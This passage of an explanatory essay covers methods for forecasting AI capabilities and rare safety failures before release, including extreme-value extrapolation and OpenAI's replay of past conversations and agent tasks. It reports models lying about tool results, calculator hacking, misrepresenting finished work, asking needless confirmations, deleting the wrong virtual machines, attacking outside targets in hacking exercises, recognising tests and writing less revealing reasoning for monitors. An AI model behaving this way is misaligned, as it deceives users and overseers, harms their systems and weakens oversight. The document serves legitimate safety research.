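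Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. GPT-3's success rates on three-digit addition, which rose from below 1% to 8% and then 80% as the model grew, correspond to values of p below 22%, about 43% and about 93%. The improvement per digit is still large, but it no longer looks like an ability that appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tasks occurred with two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

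In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found another reason that performance is hard to predict. A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option as well as the right one, and the probabilities of particular wrong options are hard to extrapolate.

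So some jumps seem to be real, and a developer who measures the right thing can predict others. The jump from 8% to 80% matters to users however it arises, because a person who needs the whole sum gets little from two correct digits. But a developer who tracked p in the smaller models would have had some warning.

### Forecasts tied to a date

A forecast of the loss assumes a given amount of computation. Forecasting what AI will be able to do by a certain date is harder, because the forecaster also has to guess how much companies will spend and how quickly their methods will improve.

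Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. Epoch AI found the forecasts for two benchmarks basically right. One was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was a rise from 24.5% to 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

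A survey like this shows that people can forecast some abilities well and still be far off on another. It doesn't measure how well OpenAI or Anthropic could have forecast their own models' abilities using their private information.

### Failures too rare for a test to show

Developers also learn little from a model's capability about how often it will do something harmful. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries, but it will almost certainly occur in a million uses after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures from tests in which none had occurred.

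They made use of the variation in a language model's answers to the same query. The elicitation probability of a query x, written p(x), is the chance that an answer to x will show the behaviour in question. An ordinary test takes one answer per query and records whether it shows the behaviour. A developer who measures p(x) can distinguish a query with a one in a hundred chance of causing a failure from one with a one in a billion chance, even if neither has caused a failure yet. Like measuring single digits instead of whole sums, this replaces a pass or fail with a probability that changes gradually.

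Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. The highest among n queries should be roughly Q(n). A developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate Q(100) or Q(1,000) directly but has to extrapolate to Q(100,000).

For this, Jones and colleagues use what they call the Gumbel-tail method. It first turns each probability into a score that rises with p:

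ψ = −log(−log p).

Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of only three patterns. In one of them, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, the share of queries that score above ψ, written S(ψ), follows a simple rule when ψ is high:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

By definition, one query in n scores above the level ψₙ that corresponds to Q(n). Putting S = 1/n into the rule gives

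−log n = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this last formula with the sign of b reversed.) The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then insert a larger n. Turning the score back into a probability gives

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, the right-hand side shrinks as n grows. It is a power law, like the part of the loss that more computation can remove.

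Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. Making n ten times larger has halved −log Q(n), so Q(n) has risen to its square root. If the pattern continues, the top 0.01% will have at least 0.1 and the top 0.001% at least about 0.32. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries from the same distribution would most likely show no failures, but 100,000 uses would almost certainly produce at least one.

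### How well the extrapolation worked

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how often models would reveal hazardous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these to make each forecast and checked it on up to 90,000 others. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which a computer can calculate in a single pass.

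As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of extending the line through the ten highest. They call this the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
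| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The probabilities were often tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02, so even a large relative error could concern an answer that almost nobody would see.

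The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The baseline underestimated the highest probability in nearly three quarters of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Most queries are harmless, and a curve fitted to all of them gives little information about the few that are harmful.

The chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of (1 − p(x)) over all the queries, where p(x) is the elicitation probability of query x. This chance can be high even when every query looks safe. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00005, it is more than 99%.

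A second experiment tested the model without any attempt to misuse it. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give a model for sales or medical work, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had yet made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. The Gumbel-tail method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

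The method assumes that the ten highest scores in the test lie on the same line that the extreme cases will follow. That is reasonable if bad queries differ only in degree, but less so for a blind spot like KataGo's, where the failures depend on a shape that ordinary games almost never contain. If the test includes nothing like that shape, the ten highest scores will come from other, milder problems, and a forecast based on them will miss the blind spot.

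Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and they warn that real attackers adapt to the model. They did not check forecasts at the scale of a real release. Their largest forecast covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while companies handle billions of queries a day.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a different method, which tries to obtain realistic queries by reusing real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

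1. Pick messages at random from people's recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader, and use it to measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
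5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and left out users who had not allowed this use of their data. They tracked 20 categories, some of forbidden content, such as hate, and others of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

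The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards, to see what it would have predicted.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Of the four cases that concern GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two.

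The logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across all 20 categories and three releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

### Compared with assuming no change

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

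Williams and colleagues had made this comparison their main test. The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but had no advantage on their overall score. The researchers had also predicted that the simulation would forecast rates better than the difficult prompts would, and it did so in 6 of 9 categories. They don't count this result as confirmation because it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) and they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

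The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
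| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts are very good, and nobody could have made them by looking at the old model. The researchers point out that the simulation did best when rates changed most, which is when it was most needed. It was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed by less.

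A developer can't use that distinction before release, because it depends on how much the rates turn out to change. At that point the developer has only a simulated rate for the new model and a real rate for the old one. These differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and in five of them the real rate then moved in the predicted direction. OpenAI's own comparisons of direction use two simulations. This is probably a better way to use the method, because errors common to both simulations cancel out.

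### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error concerned calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. This was the only new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period.

When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release after the fact, their automatic search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before any user did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew existed.

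For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. A forecast of no change would have been closer, off by a factor of about three.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation itself. Differences between the simulation and real use explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation's errors came mainly from a mismatch between the software that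 generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this mismatch.

This is encouraging for the method, because software is easier to fix than users' unpredictability. Still, a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to be almost gone.

### Events the simulation can't see

Replaying conversations also can't reveal failures that are too rare to occur in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit for detecting failures in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, but a service with ChatGPT's traffic would regularly produce much rarer ones.

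Jones and colleagues try to cover this gap by extrapolating. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the extra replays. Both approaches need some examples that point towards the failure. If a catastrophe depends on an ability or a tool the old model didn't have, the old conversations may contain no such examples. The researchers recommend that developers keep using tests designed to provoke such failures.

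### Whether models recognise the simulation

A replayed conversation should be hard for a model to tell from a real one, because a real user wrote it. Williams and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 with three measures of evaluation awareness.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model judges the conversation to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
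| The model's reasoning mentions being tested for alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The separate copy mostly recognised ordinary tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests tended to involve people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

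The method's clearest advantage is that the model shows no more sign of suspecting a test than it does with real users. When an ordinary test finds a low rate of misbehaviour, developers have to consider whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. That worry is much weaker with this method. However, the evidence covers only chat with one model, and a simulation of an agent's work can go wrong in many more ways.

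### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent working on software may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original task. A developer can rarely restore all of these to their earlier state. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could let it do the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could see the original record of each task and run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It could also look up how tools had responded in other conversations, and it had read-only access to network services.

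To measure realism, the researchers showed another language model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it. A perfect simulation would be picked 50% of the time. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real ones. They then forecast that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

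These results are better than one might expect for such a difficult setting. But the sample came from OpenAI's own staff and included only tasks for which the company had a full record of the code. Agents whose work depends on other people or on unrecorded systems would be harder to simulate.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts but has had trouble checking them. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explains that OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the outcome. The company promised to make such checks a priority.

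The card reports how closely simulated conversations with GPT-5.5 matched real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests the simulation's realism rather than its forecasts, because the model was already in use. It is still a necessary first step, and a similar check would have exposed the problem behind the calculator hacking forecast.

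OpenAI forecast that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would produce about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It forecast that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often in ChatGPT. In coding, it forecast more "severity 3" behaviour, its term for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking.

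OpenAI partly checked the coding forecast against Sol's actual use inside the company, where it saw increases of a similar size. In one case, an employee had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), but Sol could not find them and cleared out three others instead. The check wasn't fully independent, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with an unfinished version of Sol.

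Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast an improvement over Sol. On the same 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged severity 3 behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That difference is too large to be chance, but Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Excluding the tasks where either model showed this awareness hardly changed the result, but that check misses any tasks where a model suspected a test without saying so in its reasoning. The card's section on these simulations doesn't report how accurate OpenAI's earlier forecasts for Sol were.

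The simulation shows a smaller improvement than some of OpenAI's other tests. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the largest improvements came in staged tests resembling an earlier incident. Misbehaviour in those tests fell from about half of cases to none, but the post puts the improvement in realistic work settings at a factor of two or three. If the simulation is accurate, a developer who forecast Astra's everyday behaviour from the staged tests would have been far too optimistic.

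### When future use differs from past use

Every forecast based on old conversations relies on people using the new model much as they used the last one. That was roughly true for the GPT-5.4 forecasts, where using GPT-5.2's conversations added only a little error. But rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues suspect that changes to the model's instructions caused some of this variation, and they now think it would be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

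A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), tested the assumption with much older data. It replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection contributed in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for ordinary chat were surprisingly good, nearly all within about a factor of ten of the real rate. The old conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. But in the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

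The age of the data explains the larger errors for agents better than any inherent difficulty in forecasting them. The forecasts suffered mainly because people had changed how they used the models. In 2023, people rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks. When the forecasts for GPT-5.4 used recent conversations, the median error was about 1.4 in those six categories and 1.5 in the other 14, although the six included the very large error on calculator hacking.

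More autonomy makes such changes more likely. When developers give an agent a new tool or let it work for a day instead of an hour, it meets situations that no earlier conversation contains. An agent's own actions also create many of the situations it meets. In the simulation, the new model takes over only for the last part of each task, so it starts from wherever the old model left off. If the new model would have taken a different route from the beginning, the simulation doesn't show where that route leads.

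Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, summarised in OpenAI's card for Astra, show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the situation. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500. In the replay of ordinary coding tasks, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.063%. The monitor's flags and the institute's attack counts measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But if 1% of an agent's future tasks resembled the first version of the exercise, its overall rate of misbehaviour would nearly triple, and a forecast from past tasks would miss the increase.

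The method also depends on the grader, and checking the forecast after release doesn't remove this weakness. The grader often relies on the model's written reasoning to recognise misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. If a model's reasoning stopped showing its intentions, the grader would miss the same misbehaviour in the simulation and in real use. The forecast would then match the measured rate, but both would be too low.
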